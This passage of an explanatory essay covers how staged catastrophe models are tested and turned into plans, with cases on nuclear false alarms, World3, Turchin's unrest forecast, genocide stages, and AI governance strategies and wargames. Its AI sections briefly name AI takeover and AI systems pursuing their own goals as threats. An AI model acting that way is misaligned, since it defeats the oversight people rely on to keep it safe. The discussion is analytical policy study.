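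The survival analysis gives him some support, because the risk changed with age in a similar way in several parts of the world. The Crisis Database supports the doubters, because the consequences of a crisis were hard to predict. Both could be right, since the average risk of a state ending may follow a pattern even if nobody can use it to predict whether a particular government will reform in time.

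## How can a model be tested when its final stage has never happened?

The early stages of some catastrophes have occurred many times without leading to the last one, so researchers can test parts of a staged model even if its final stage has never happened. The final stage itself is harder to check. Historians can compare a theory about how states end with hundreds of cases, but they have no record of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, or of a worldwide industrial collapse.

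### Four claims that need different tests

A staged model combines several kinds of claim, and evidence for one may reveal nothing about the others. The imaginary epidemic can illustrate them:

- **Order.** The disease spreads nationally before it causes mass illness. Outbreaks that skip a stage or go through the stages in another order count against this.
- **Rate.** Three local clusters in ten escape. To check this, health authorities have to count every cluster, including those that died out after two patients.
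- **Dependence.** An outbreak that escapes its first town is also harder than average to stop later. Separate averages for the two stages cannot show this, so someone has to follow the same outbreaks through both.
- **Effect of intervention.** Hiring more contact tracers lowers the share of clusters that escape. Towns with more tracers may also be richer, so the best test would assign the extra tracers to towns at random.

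The records of democratic decline, for example, support estimates of some rates but reveal much less about whether acting early causes recovery.

Even if the last stage has never happened, the early stages can set an upper limit on the chance of the full sequence. If six in 1,000 alarms get past the first check, at most six in 1,000 can lead to war by that route, however badly people handle the rest. The later stages determine how far the true figure falls below that limit. Engineers call this approach *precursor analysis* because they study events that went part of the way to an accident.

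### False alarms and nuclear war

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) took this approach in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. In an inadvertent war, one country mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what its leaders believe is a counterattack. Weather, wild animals, a faulty computer chip and a misloaded training tape have all caused false alarms.

The researchers assumed that the Russian warning system works much like the American one, which has four steps:

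1. A satellite or radar detects a possible launch, and operators hold a *missile display conference* to investigate. Between 1977 and 1983 they held 43 to 255 of these a year, or 999 in all.
2. If a second type of sensor seems to confirm the launch, they hold a *threat assessment conference*. This happened six times in the same seven years.
3. If they are highly confident that the attack is real, they hold a *missile attack conference* and brief the president. Barrett and colleagues knew of no American case and only one Russian equivalent, in 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket resembled a missile from a submarine.
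4. The country's leader decides whether to launch before the incoming missiles could prevent a coordinated reply. No leader has ever launched.

About 0.6 per cent of the alarms that reached the first step also reached the second. This is a direct estimate of a pass probability, but it is old because the American warning command stopped releasing such counts in the mid-1980s.

There is hardly any data on the later steps. For a step that no false alarm has yet passed, Barrett and colleagues first treated every pass probability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, then adjusted for the number of alarms that had stopped there. After n such alarms, the average estimate is 1/(n + 2). The single case from 1995 therefore gives an average launch probability of one in three, with a 90 per cent range from about 2.5 to 78 per cent. The average would fall to 1 per cent only after leaders had faced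 and dismissed 98 false alarms.

A simplified calculation for one country in calm times shows how much the estimated risk of war depends on the last step, the chance of a launch. Six threat assessment conferences in seven years is about 0.86 a year. Suppose the country has held 30 of them and none has led to a missile attack conference, so the rule gives 1/32 for the third step. If the chance of a launch is then one in three, the risk of war is 0.86 × 1/32 × 1/3, or about 0.9 per cent a year. Raising the chance of a launch from 2.5 to 78 per cent increases the annual risk about thirtyfold, from 0.07 to 2.1 per cent.

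The full model covers both countries and includes periods of crisis. It gives a mean risk of 2 per cent a year and a median of 0.9 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. If leaders would never launch on a false alarm in calm times, the mean falls to 1 per cent and the range is 0.001 to 5 per cent. Barrett and colleagues found that the inputs contributing most to this uncertainty were the launch decision, the time available to decide, the number of threat assessment conferences, and whether the apparent missiles came from land or from submarines. Better records could reduce the uncertainty about some of these inputs, but only real emergencies would show how leaders decide.

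The rule for unobserved failures also has the odd effect of raising the estimated chance of getting past the third step when there have been fewer false alarms, because fewer have stopped there. Better sensors make false alarms rarer, which leaves less evidence about how people would handle an alarm.

The absence of war does little to narrow the range. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without an inadvertent war could rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only an annual risk above 8 per cent. If the risk were 2 per cent a year, the chance of getting through 37 years without such a war would still be 47 per cent. The engineer Martin Hellman had earlier put the risk of a US–Russian nuclear war from all causes at about 1 per cent a year, which is close to the model's median. But his estimate does not independently support the model, because Barrett and colleagues took their figures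 for how often crises occur from him.

Dependence between the steps strongly affects the model's results. During a crisis, one type of sensor may be enough to convince officers that an attack is under way, and leaders may be more willing to believe them. The researchers assumed that crises are rare and last 13 to 30 days, so the two countries would spend less than 0.2 per cent of the time in one, yet crises account for about half of the total risk. No leader has faced a missile attack conference during a crisis, so the model treats every launch probability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely in that case.

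The model's estimates of what would reduce the risk are the least tested. A missile from a submarine near the coast may leave leaders no time to decide. If operators need 3.5 minutes on average to resolve an alarm, the modelled chance that it is still unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/3.5). This falls from 100 per cent at zero minutes to 1 per cent after 16 minutes. Barrett and colleagues estimated that moving both countries' submarines far from each other's coasts would cut the median risk from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year. But they assumed the exponential form of this formula and suggested checking it against data from real alarms.

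### World3 and the limits to growth

False alarms keep happening, so researchers can count them, but they can check a model of the world economy against only one history. The best-known example is World3, the computer model used for the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972). A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built it to explore what happens when population and industry keep growing on a finite planet.

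Two feedback loops drive growth in World3. A larger population has more children, and factories produce machines for more factories. Other loops hold growth back. When there is less food per person, more people die. Pollution shortens lives and damages harvests. As the best mines run out, companies need more machinery to extract each tonne of metal. These effects often come after a delay, so population and industry can overshoot the level the planet can support and then fall.

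In the *standard run*, which includes no major change in policy or behaviour, a shortage of resources causes the collapse. Graham Turner explains in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (2014) that extracting resources takes only 5 per cent of the world's industrial capital while more than half of the original resources remain, but half of that capital once 70 per cent of the resources are gone. Too little capital is then left to replace worn-out factories, and industrial output per person drops steeply from about 2015. Food and services then decline, death rates rise from about 2020, and the population falls by roughly half a billion a decade from about 2030. Doubling the resources in the model does not prevent a collapse, because industry grows until pollution causes one instead.

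The MIT team also tested a set of corrections, including effective birth control, smaller families, a limit on industrial growth, recycling and soil conservation. When these began in 1975, population and living standards levelled off. When they began in 2000, population and pollution reached much higher levels, and during the 25-year delay the simulated world used as many resources as it used in 125 years of the first run. The team concluded that the longer growth continues, the fewer stable futures remain possible. This closing window follows from the model's equations. Nobody introduced the whole set of policies in either year, so their effects cannot be checked against history.

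Several researchers have compared the runs with what happened later. Graham Turner's *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (2008) used data from 1970 to 2000 and found a close match with the standard run. His 2014 update, with data up to 2010, found the same for most variables, though its data on industrial output ended in 2007. The match was least certain for resources, whose depletion causes the collapse in the standard run. Depletion followed that run under a low estimate of the world's total energy resources, but followed a run with rapid technological progress under a high estimate.

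Gaya Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) compared newer data with four runs. The two closest matches were the runs with doubled resources and with rapid technological progress, and only the first ends in collapse. The standard run was no longer among the best two. *Recalibration of limits to growth*, by Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024), adjusted the inputs of a later version of World3 to fit the data better. The recalibrated model still produces a collapse, but most variables peak higher and a few years later.

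These matches are weak evidence for a coming collapse because the runs look much alike until growth stops. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of collapse at 20 per cent and the chance of a gentle levelling-off at 80 per cent. If data like those up to 2010 had a 90 per cent chance of appearing before a collapse and a 75 per cent chance before a levelling-off, the match raises the chance of collapse only to 23 per cent. Nebel and colleagues' result adds even less, because they chose their inputs to fit the data.

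A turning point with a date offers a better test. The economist John Quiggin (2015), in *Is global collapse imminent?*, pointed out that Turner had predicted the turning point for 2015, only months after Quiggin first wrote. World industrial output per person did not begin a steep fall that year. The world's death rate did rise in 2020, as in the standard run, but the cause was COVID-19, not the sequence in the model, where industry collapses first and leaves people short of food and health care.

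Defenders can reply that the MIT team never claimed to know the dates. It wrote that the exact timing was not meaningful and that growth would stop before 2100 unless the system changed. Critics had found that changing three industrial inputs by 10 per cent greatly altered the results. When Turner repeated this test, the collapse still came, but only after output per person had stayed level for decades. A missed date is therefore less damaging to the model, but 40 years of matching data are also little help in predicting when a collapse would come. After an expected slump failed to arrive, one user of Nebel and colleagues' version similarly concluded in *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* that the program could offer only rough guidelines.

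### Turchin's forecast for the 2010s

Peter Turchin's forecast had a firmer deadline. In a 2010 letter to *Nature*, he wrote that the United States and western Europe would probably become less stable over the following ten years. He did not specify how to measure instability, how much it would increase or exactly how probable the increase was.

The forecast drew on structural-demographic theory and its Political Stress Indicator, which is the product of three numbers:

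Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

- MMP, mass mobilisation potential, rises when wages fall behind the economy and when more people live in cities or are in their twenties.
- EMP, elite mobilisation potential, rises when more members of the elite compete for income and government posts.
- SFD, state fiscal distress, is public debt as a share of national income, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government.

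Because the three are multiplied together, moderate changes add up quickly. If each rises by a fifth, the indicator rises by 73 per cent.

Turchin and Andrey Korotayev, another supporter of the theory, checked the forecast in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*. They used a news-based archive to count riots and peaceful anti-government demonstrations of about 100 or more people. In both the United States and Britain, the yearly number of each rose roughly tenfold after 2010. The data ended in 2018, so the result did not depend on the unrest of 2020.

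Forecasting the rise in unrest was a real success, because unrest had been declining for decades and extending that trend would have predicted more calm. But most of the increase was in demonstrations. In the United States, they were five times as common as riots after 2010, whereas riots had dominated the unrest of the late 1960s. Frequent peaceful protests may be a sign that a country is under strain, but they may also show that its citizens trust they can protest safely.

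Several other explanations also fit a rise in unrest, and each has its own implications:

| Explanation | What else it would lead us to expect |
|---|---|
| Structural pressure | The largest increases in countries where the indicator rose most, and continued unrest until the pressure eases |
| A 50-year cycle | A peak in the United States around 2020, whatever happened to wages or debt, followed by a decline |
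| The 2008 financial crisis | The most unrest where unemployment rose most, fading as jobs returned |
| Imitation and social media | Similar timing in many countries, even where structural pressures differed |

Turchin's letter mentioned the cycle. Mauldin Economics' *This Was All Predicted 10 Years Ago* quotes him as saying that instability in the United States had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, and could peak again around 2020. The later article attributes the forecast to the structural model alone. Both the cycle and the structural model predicted unrest in the 2010s, so the unrest of that decade cannot show which was right.

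Turchin and Korotayev also found that unrest increased in France, Italy and Spain, and described the pattern after 2010 as remarkably similar in all five countries. They took this as support for the theory, but imitation between countries or a shared economic shock would explain it at least as well. They had full structural models only for the United States and Britain, so they could not check whether unrest rose most where pressure had risen most.

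### How hindsight and survival distort the record

People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This *hindsight bias* can affect how researchers assign events to stages. A historian who knows that revolution broke out in France in 1789 may read the monarchy's debts as the start of a final crisis, even if similar debts elsewhere did not lead to revolution. Researchers can reduce this bias by setting numerical thresholds for the stages in advance, or by asking people to classify each decade from records that do not reveal what came next.

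Researchers can create a pattern by choosing which cases and measures to include. The historical studies that Turchin and Korotayev cite in support of the theory all start from crises, so they can't show how often the same warning signs appeared and no crisis followed.

The choice of measures also affects the test. Turchin and Korotayev scored two of the archive's eight types of domestic conflict, which was sensible because several of the others are rare in rich democracies. But if eight unrelated measures each had a 30 per cent chance of rising in any decade, the chance of at least two rising would be 74 per cent. A forecaster who picks the measures afterwards can therefore usually find some support for the forecast.

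Extinction poses a further problem, known as an *observer-selection effect*, because nobody can look back on the extinction of their own species. Suppose there are 1,000 inhabited planets, half with a 10 per cent chance of extinction each century and half with a 50 per cent chance. After five centuries, people survive on about 295 of the safer planets and 16 of the more dangerous ones. All of them find a history without an extinction. Anyone who estimated the risk directly from that history would get zero, and the people on the 16 dangerous planets would be badly wrong. Most survivors live on the safer planets, but philosophers disagree about whether people can conclude from this that their own world is safe.

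The effect is weaker for catastrophes that leave many survivors to record them. It is weaker still for early stages. Hundreds of missile display conferences a year don't harm the people who count them, which is one reason precursors are so useful. But the record of near misses may still make the risk look somewhat lower than it is, because worlds where a near miss became a fatal war have fewer people left to study the record.

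### What a strong test would look like

A strong test begins before anyone knows the results. For structural-demographic theory, researchers could publish forecasts for every country with usable data, including the calm ones. They would define each stage with a number, for example calling pressure high if the indicator had risen by half in ten years and unrest major if riots recorded in a named archive doubled over the next ten. They would also give a probability for each country.

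Afterwards, people outside the group would score every forecast. A common method is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. The model's average score would have to be lower than those of rival theories and of a simple forecast that gave every country the same historical rate.

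Some forecasters have come close to this. Richard Cincotta (2021) reviewed forecasts that he and a colleague began in 2007 at the US National Intelligence Council. They used populations' age structures to predict where high levels of democracy would appear or disappear between 2010 and 2020. He judged the results surprisingly good but said they had overestimated liberalisation. Bryce Space and Technology's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* scored a large collection of forecasts rather than a few famous ones. Forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion, and predicted dates were as likely to be too early as too late.

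A full count matters because a useful warning can still be wrong most of the time. Suppose researchers follow 100 countries for a decade and get these results:

| | Major unrest | No major unrest | Share with major unrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| High pressure | 12 | 18 | 40% |
| Lower pressure | 7 | 63 | 10% |

High pressure would make major unrest four times as likely, but 18 of the 30 warnings would be false alarms. Someone who studied only the 19 countries with major unrest would find high pressure in most of them and miss the false alarms.

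Some of those 18 governments may have reacted to the pressure by raising wages or reducing debt. If their reforms prevented unrest, the theory was right about the danger, even though the warning looks like a false alarm. But a forecaster could use the same argument to excuse any failure. The researchers should write down beforehand which reforms would count as corrections and how soon those reforms would have to lower the indicator. If pressure stays high, nobody makes those reforms, and the country remains calm, the warning counts as a failure.

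## How does a staged scenario become a plan of action?

People often have to act on a staged scenario before anyone can test it properly, because some corrections take years to prepare. To turn the scenario into a plan, they need to work out who could stop the process at each stage, what those people would need, and when they would have to start. They can do this without knowing exactly how likely the scenario is, but they should know which of its claims the plan depends on.

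### Three ways to plan

Theories of change come from programme evaluation, the study of whether social programmes work. The American evaluator Carol Weiss popularised the term in 1995 while writing about community programmes that tried to improve many things at once. Comparing a neighbourhood before and after such a programme could show that it had failed, but not why. Weiss urged evaluators to write down each step the organisers expected and check whether it happened. For example, if a ministry pays for district laboratories and an epidemic still escapes, evaluators can find out whether the laboratories were slow or doctors never sent them samples.

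Scenario planning comes from military and business strategy. Planners describe several plausible futures and ask which of their options would work in each. Herman Kahn pioneered the method in the 1960s at RAND, an American research organisation. It became popular in business after the oil company Shell used it to come through the 1973 oil crisis better than its competitors, according to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024).

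Backcasting starts from a future people want and works backwards to what has to happen first. Amory Lovins planned energy policy this way in the 1970s, and the Canadian researcher John Robinson named the method in 1982.

The three methods work well together. Suppose the ministry wants to contain every new infection within the district where it first appears by 2035. The ministry uses backcasting to work out that the laboratories must open by 2033, so technicians must begin training by 2030. Its theory of change depends on doctors sending samples from sick patients. Through scenario planning, it then finds that if an infection spreads for weeks without symptoms, nobody visits a doctor and the laboratories receive no samples. The ministry might therefore test sewage as well.

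The number of possible scenarios grows quickly as planners add uncertain features of the world. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies existential risk, describes how people planning for AI combine features such as how soon advanced AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe. Two features with three possible values each give nine scenarios. A study of European competition law used five features, which gave 486 scenarios, and another study used 14, which gave more than 15 million. The researchers in the second study surveyed experts and grouped their answers into four scenarios, but these are only as reliable as the experts' forecasts.

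Planners can also consider each feature separately, but they may miss how the features interact. For example, slow progress in AI might look safer when considered alone, but if AI proves easy to make safe, people might prefer to have its benefits sooner.

### What each correction needs

A plan begins by naming the outcome to prevent, dividing the path to it into stages and listing the possible corrections. *A Strategic Framework for Mass Atrocity Prevention* (2013) follows a similar order: it defines the crimes, identifies the stages by which a society descends into them, and matches policies to the risk factors. Each correction then needs five details:

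- an *actor*, such as a particular court or ministry, because a call for "the international community" to respond gives nobody a task
- a *capability*, meaning the staff, money or legal powers the actor must have
- a *warning signal* that tells the actor to begin
- a *deadline*, the last date when the actor can begin and still finish before the window closes
- a *testable assumption* about why the correction would work

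The deadline for acting can be much earlier than it first appears. Suppose several judges will retire in 18 months, which would allow a hostile government to fill the constitutional court with loyalists. If reformers need four months to win support for a law protecting the court and eight months to pass it, they must start within six months. A warning signal that usually appears only nine months before the retirements would come three months too late.

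### A plan against democratic decline

The political scientist Anna Lührmann divides the gradual decline of a democracy into three stages. First, citizens become discontented with democratic parties and institutions. Next, *anti-pluralists*, politicians who aren't committed to democratic norms, exploit this discontent to win power. Once in office, they erode the institutions that limit them.

She suggests corrections for each stage. The table turns some of them into a plan for an imaginary country, with invented signals and deadlines.

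| | Discontent grows | Anti-pluralists seek power | The government erodes institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Deal with neglected grievances | Keep anti-pluralists out of government | Block attacks on courts, media and elections |
| Actor | Governing parties | Party leaders and campaigners | Judges, opposition parties and civic groups |
| Capability | Local branches that hear complaints, and a majority to act on them | A campaign that appeals across the political divide | Independent courts and a united opposition |
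| Warning signal | Trust in institutions falls two years running | A growing party denies that its opponents are legitimate | The government defies a court or rewrites election rules |
| Deadline | Two years before the election | The start of the campaign | A year before the government can appoint most senior judges |
| Assumption to test | Trust rises where public services improve | Opponents of anti-pluralists turn out to vote | Officials obey rulings against the government |

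Writing down the assumptions helps because some plausible ones are wrong. Learning about democracy, for example, does not always increase support for it. Lührmann recommends civic education as a remedy for discontent, but a programme in the Democratic Republic of Congo lowered participants' support for democracy, even though it made them more knowledgeable, tolerant and politically active. The researchers who studied it thought participants had learned what democracy should look like and seen how far their own country fell short. Civic education may therefore do little good unless the institutions improve too.

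The assumption about turnout also needs checking. In Western Europe in 2019, about half of voters clearly opposed populist radical-right parties, while about a tenth identified with them. But supporters were somewhat more likely to vote than opponents, at 83 per cent against 76 per cent.

Warning signals can also fail to appear before a party first wins power, so monitoring has to continue after the election. Hugo Chávez's party in Venezuela was openly anti-pluralist before it won in 1998, but Fidesz in Hungary and the AKP in Turkey became anti-pluralist only gradually. Someone who checked their statements before their first victories could have missed the danger.

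Once a party shows anti-pluralist tendencies, its rivals face a dilemma. If they shut it out, it can pose as a victim and society may become more polarised, but bringing it into government makes it respectable. In Europe between the world wars, politicians who brought anti-pluralists into government to control them enabled them to take over. Lührmann proposes *critical engagement*, which reserves legal sanctions for the most radical leaders and groups while trying to win over their moderate supporters. She acknowledges that researchers still need to test such strategies.

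A correction for one stage can also do damage at the next. A law that makes it easier to ban extremist parties might keep anti-pluralists out of power, but if they win anyway, they can use it against the opposition. Planners should therefore consider what would happen if each correction failed.

In the last stage, several actors usually have to work together. South Korea's legislature impeached President Park Geun-hye, who left office in 2017, mainly because a corruption scandal had turned the public against her and protesters and the media were demanding action. A plan that named only the legislature would have left out the public, protesters and media that pushed it to act. Because most democracies that begin to decline later break down, Lührmann considers it most important to prevent the decline from starting.

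### Stanton's stages of genocide

Gregory Stanton, the founder of the campaign group Genocide Watch, created the best-known staged model of genocide. He first presented it to the US State Department in 1996. *The Eight Stages of Genocide* (Stanton, 1998) gives preventive measures for each stage:

| Stage | What happens | Preventive measures |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | People divide society into "us" and "them" | Build institutions that cross ethnic and religious lines |
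| Symbolization | Names, colours or clothing mark out a group | Ban hate symbols and hate speech |
| Dehumanization | Propaganda compares the group to vermin or disease | Shut down hate radio and punish hate crimes promptly |
| Organization | The state or extremists train and arm militias | Outlaw militias and impose arms embargoes |
| Polarization | Extremists drive groups apart and silence moderates | Protect moderate leaders and seize extremists' assets |
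| Preparation | Killers draw up death lists and separate the victims | Declare an alert and prepare armed intervention |
| Extermination | Mass killing begins | Intervene with overwhelming force and protect escape routes |
| Denial | Perpetrators hide evidence and blame the victims | Put them on trial |

Different people can intervene at different stages. Teachers, clergy and legislators can do much of the early work of prevention, but Stanton thinks only rapid armed intervention can stop the killing once it has begun. Public Seminar's *Preventing Genocide* (2024) argues that the staged view is useful because it shows several chances to act before then.

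Early measures can fail if the public does not support them. Burundi banned the words "Hutu" and "Tutsi" until the 1980s, but people used code words. Stanton contrasts this with Bulgaria during the Second World War, where religious leaders denounced the yellow star that the Nazis used to mark Jews and the government refused to distribute it.

In 2012 Stanton added two stages, discrimination and persecution. The Perpetrator Studies Network's *The Ten Stages of Genocide* (2023) explains that he sees the stages as overlapping processes, nested like Russian dolls with classification at the centre. He has always said that genocide is not linear, but he also holds that the later stages must logically follow the earlier ones. That order is plausible, since killers have to distinguish a group before they can target it, but an observer cannot use it to predict which stage will come next, or when.

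The signs of different stages also overlap. In the 1998 version, persecutors force victims to wear identifying symbols during both symbolization and preparation. An observer could not tell from such badges alone whether to campaign against hate symbols or organise a rescue. Stanton also accepts that every society classifies people and gives groups names, so treating classification and symbolization as warnings would raise false alarms almost everywhere.

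Other scholars object to fixed sequences in general. Verdeja (2019), in *Critical Genocide Studies and Mass Atrocity Prevention*, criticises models in which violence naturally escalates and then subsides. He says they do not fit the genocides of indigenous peoples in settler democracies, or many cases in Africa and the Middle East. SSRC's *Genocide and the canon of historical tragedy* warns against accounts that allow only two endings, a completed genocide or a foreign military intervention. Such accounts leave out the cases planners need to study, in which violence de-escalates.

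A more flexible plan treats the stages as processes that can run at the same time. The Auschwitz Institute's *Training Resource Manual for Genocide and Mass Atrocity Prevention* defines early-stage prevention by its aim of addressing the underlying causes, so it can continue even during a conflict. A government that finds militias forming should disarm them and also keep hate propaganda off the air.

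### Diagrams of the path to catastrophe

Some researchers draw the path as a *causal diagram*, in which arrows connect each event to those it could cause. One by Convergence Analysis describes how dangerous research could end in an existential catastrophe:

research → spread of the knowledge → use of the knowledge → first harm → collapse of civilisation → existential catastrophe

Planners match each measure to the step it is meant to block. For example, journals could withhold dangerous details to limit the spread of knowledge, and seed banks could help survivors recover from a collapse.

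The diagram also includes shortcuts that skip stages. Military scientists might release a pathogen they had developed, without the knowledge spreading to anyone else. A laboratory accident could happen without the knowledge spreading or anyone deciding to use it. Some disasters might kill everyone without a period of collapse, in which case seed banks would be useless.

Overlooking a shortcut can make a measure look better than it is. Suppose that, in 1,000 possible futures, six have a pandemic caused by someone who read published research, and four have one caused by a laboratory accident. If stricter publishing rules prevented half of the pandemics in the first group, the total would fall from ten to seven. A planner who had overlooked accidents would think the rules had halved the risk.

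Convergence Analysis did not design these diagrams for slow catastrophes or feedback loops, so they suit the release of a virus better than gradual disempowerment, in which each loss of influence makes the next more likely. More detailed diagrams can include more causes, but they take a lot of work and depend on the connections being right.

### Planning backwards from safety

A *theory of victory* applies backcasting to existential risk. Convergence Analysis defines it as a secure end state combined with a strategy for reaching it. The end state should keep the risk negligible for a very long time and leave people free to decide what future they want. The strategy should be plausible, guide action, and work across the scenarios people might face. This may require a set of conditional plans, with a different strategy or end state for each scenario.

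Even a low yearly risk does not count as security if it stays constant, because it accumulates. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century is about 63 per cent. If the yearly risk starts at 1 per cent but halves every decade, the total chance never exceeds about 18 per cent.

Nuclear weapons inspired early plans of this kind. In 1945 the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States could use its temporary nuclear monopoly to force other countries to disarm, by war if necessary. Albert Einstein favoured a world government and argued that even the least destructive victory in a preventive war would leave western Europe in ruins. Neither plan succeeded. Nuclear deterrence has so far prevented another nuclear attack, but Convergence Analysis does not regard it as a secure end state because it depends on leaders behaving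 rationally.

For AI, the group considers three theories of victory:

- A *moratorium* would stop development beyond a certain level everywhere. It would require unprecedented cooperation, and countries would have strong incentives to cheat.
- An *AI leviathan* would be a well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, powerful enough to enforce safety worldwide. If its designers made a mistake, people might never be able to correct it.
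- *Defensive acceleration* would develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. But companies may not find this profitable, and it can be hard to tell in advance which technologies will mainly help defenders.

Planners can instead start from threats. They list the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, such as misuse, accidents or systems pursuing their own goals, and try to block each one. Convergence Analysis argues that it is easier to aim for one good outcome than to avoid many bad ones. A plan against one threat can also worsen another. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee shuts down a dangerous AI but ends up controlling a superintelligence. A planner who started from a secure and open future would also have to work out how the committee would give up that power.

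However, people who disagree about the best future may still agree on the threats. Those who want a moratorium and those who want faster progress can both support better security at AI companies. Distant end states can also be too vague to act on. Convergence Analysis concedes that the leviathan idea does not settle who should build the system or how it would represent everyone's interests. Some of the routes to safety it reviews are hardly plans, such as the one in which making AI safe turns out to be much easier than expected.

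The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, combines the two approaches. Its paper *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, compares nine broad strategies by how feasible they are and how well they deal with three threats: AI takeover, war, and the concentration of power. Better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable under almost all nine. A larger American lead over China looks less valuable in strategies that try to preserve an international balance of power.

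The nine ratings are subjective, but the comparison suggests that planners can sensibly begin with measures almost every strategy needs while they investigate the questions on which the strategies differ, such as how fast AI will advance.

### What 43 games of Intelligence Rising found

Planners can also give people roles and let them try to defeat one another's plans. In Intelligence Rising, teams play the US and Chinese governments and large technology companies as AI becomes more powerful. Each team usually chooses two policies a turn and divides its research effort between projects, some of them secret. The facilitator decides what happens next, sometimes by rolling dice.

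Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Companies almost always began racing when their research was public. They told governments that safety mattered but often neglected it themselves. Governments tended to react late, and those that acted firmly at first sometimes turned to other matters. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked to stop its rival from completing the most advanced AI. Theft of AI models and research secrets was among the most common events, and it often surprised players near the end.

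Good outcomes in the games nearly always required rivals to cooperate. They had the best chance when they recognised the danger early, built trust over several years, and agreed on treaties with strict verification. Agreements made in the last few turns often broke down. At least one team championed safety in almost every game, but this did not guarantee a good outcome.

The number of games that ended in war cannot be used to estimate the chance of a real war. The designers wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, so the finding that governments fall behind is partly built into the game. The three facilitators also helped design the game, judged the players' actions and co-wrote the study. They filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. They also regularly exchanged lessons, so their impressions are not independent.

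The players were mostly young, well educated and from Europe or North America, and many were already interested in AI risk, so their portrayal of Chinese leaders is weak evidence of what those leaders would do. No team played a start-up, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that start-ups went on to lead much of the real AI development.

The game is better suited to finding gaps in a plan. If players steal an AI model that a treaty was supposed to protect, the planners have found a weakness worth investigating, even if the theft happened in only one game.

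### How such plans go wrong

Plans can fail because they leave out important actors, including the planners themselves. Verdeja quotes a Nigerian activist who said that Western officials discuss jihadi violence in Africa without asking how their own actions in Libya made it worse. If these officials drew a causal diagram, they might include themselves only as people who could help. Local groups who checked the diagram could point out such gaps.

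Another danger is mistaking a vivid story for a forecast. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. Those asked about a break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland gave a higher probability than those asked about a break for any reason. The invasion made the story easier to imagine, but adding a detail can never make a story more likely.

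One part of a story may also come true by luck. The game Intelligence Rising made AI advance faster than its designers expected, partly so that players would take rapid progress seriously. Real progress turned out to be closer to the game's pace than to the designers' estimates. This does not make the game's wars and treaties more likely. To avoid trusting a whole story because one part came true, planners can write several scenarios and prepare for what they have in common.

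Many plans also have no rule for when to give up. People who have worked on a plan for years can usually find a reason to continue, so planners should set the rule at the start and ask someone outside the project to apply it. The health ministry could decide, for example, to stop expanding its laboratories if doctors still send fewer than half of suspicious cases for testing after a year. The ministry should also run drills with simulated cases, because a quiet year is weak evidence that the plan works.

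Some plans should end as soon as a particular condition changes. Russell's proposal depended on the United States being the only country with nuclear weapons. After the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, carrying out the plan would have meant threatening a country that could eventually strike back with nuclear weapons.

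## At which stage does action do most good?

A plan usually lists more corrections than anyone can afford, so planners must choose which stages to fund. The chance of the worst outcome is c × g × e, the product of one probability for each of the three defence layers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude from this that planners should ask which of the three probabilities they can halve the most times with the money they have.

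### What a halving costs

Halving the probability of any one stage halves the probability of the whole catastrophe. For the engineered virus, the three probabilities were 10, 20 and 1 per cent, which multiply to 1 in 5,000. If stricter control of dangerous pathogens cut the first to 5 per cent, the overall probability would fall to 1 in 10,000. Shelters that cut the last to 0.5 per cent would have the same effect.

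Comparing percentage points would be a mistake, because the same half-point cut lowers the total risk by different amounts at different stages. Cutting the chance of an outbreak from 10 to 9.5 per cent lowers the total risk by 5 per cent, while cutting the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone from 1 to 0.5 per cent lowers it by 50 per cent.

The stage with the highest pass probability is not necessarily the best target either. Halving a 98 per cent chance that a threat gets through a stage means raising the chance of correction from 2 to 51 per cent, whereas halving a 10 per cent chance means raising it only from 90 to 95 per cent. In the interview *Owen Cotton-Barratt on epistemic systems & layers of defence* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Cotton-Barratt explains that a nearly certain failure often has several causes, each sufficient alone, so removing one changes little.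 A large asteroid impact, for example, is almost bound to cause a global catastrophe, so he and his colleagues would spend money on deflecting asteroids and securing food, and nothing on the stage in between.

Arden Koehler, who interviewed Cotton-Barratt, objected that a stage might look hopeless only because nobody had worked on it. He agreed that his argument relied on assumptions about why the probability was high. Planners therefore need to find out why it is high before they decide against working on a stage.

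Few measures halve a probability exactly, but planners can count smaller cuts as fractions of a halving. Two successive cuts of 30 per cent leave 49 per cent of the risk, so each counts as about half a halving.

### One layer or all three?

Suppose each halving costs $10 million in prevention, $20 million in response and $40 million in resilience, no matter how many have already been bought. The planners should then spend everything on prevention. A budget of $170 million would buy 17 halvings there, and every $20 million moved to response would lose two halvings to gain one.

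In practice, people tend to use the cheapest measures first, so costs rise. Suppose the first halvings cost the same as before, but each further halving in a layer costs twice as much as the last:

| Cost in $ million | First halving | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Response | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Resilience | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |

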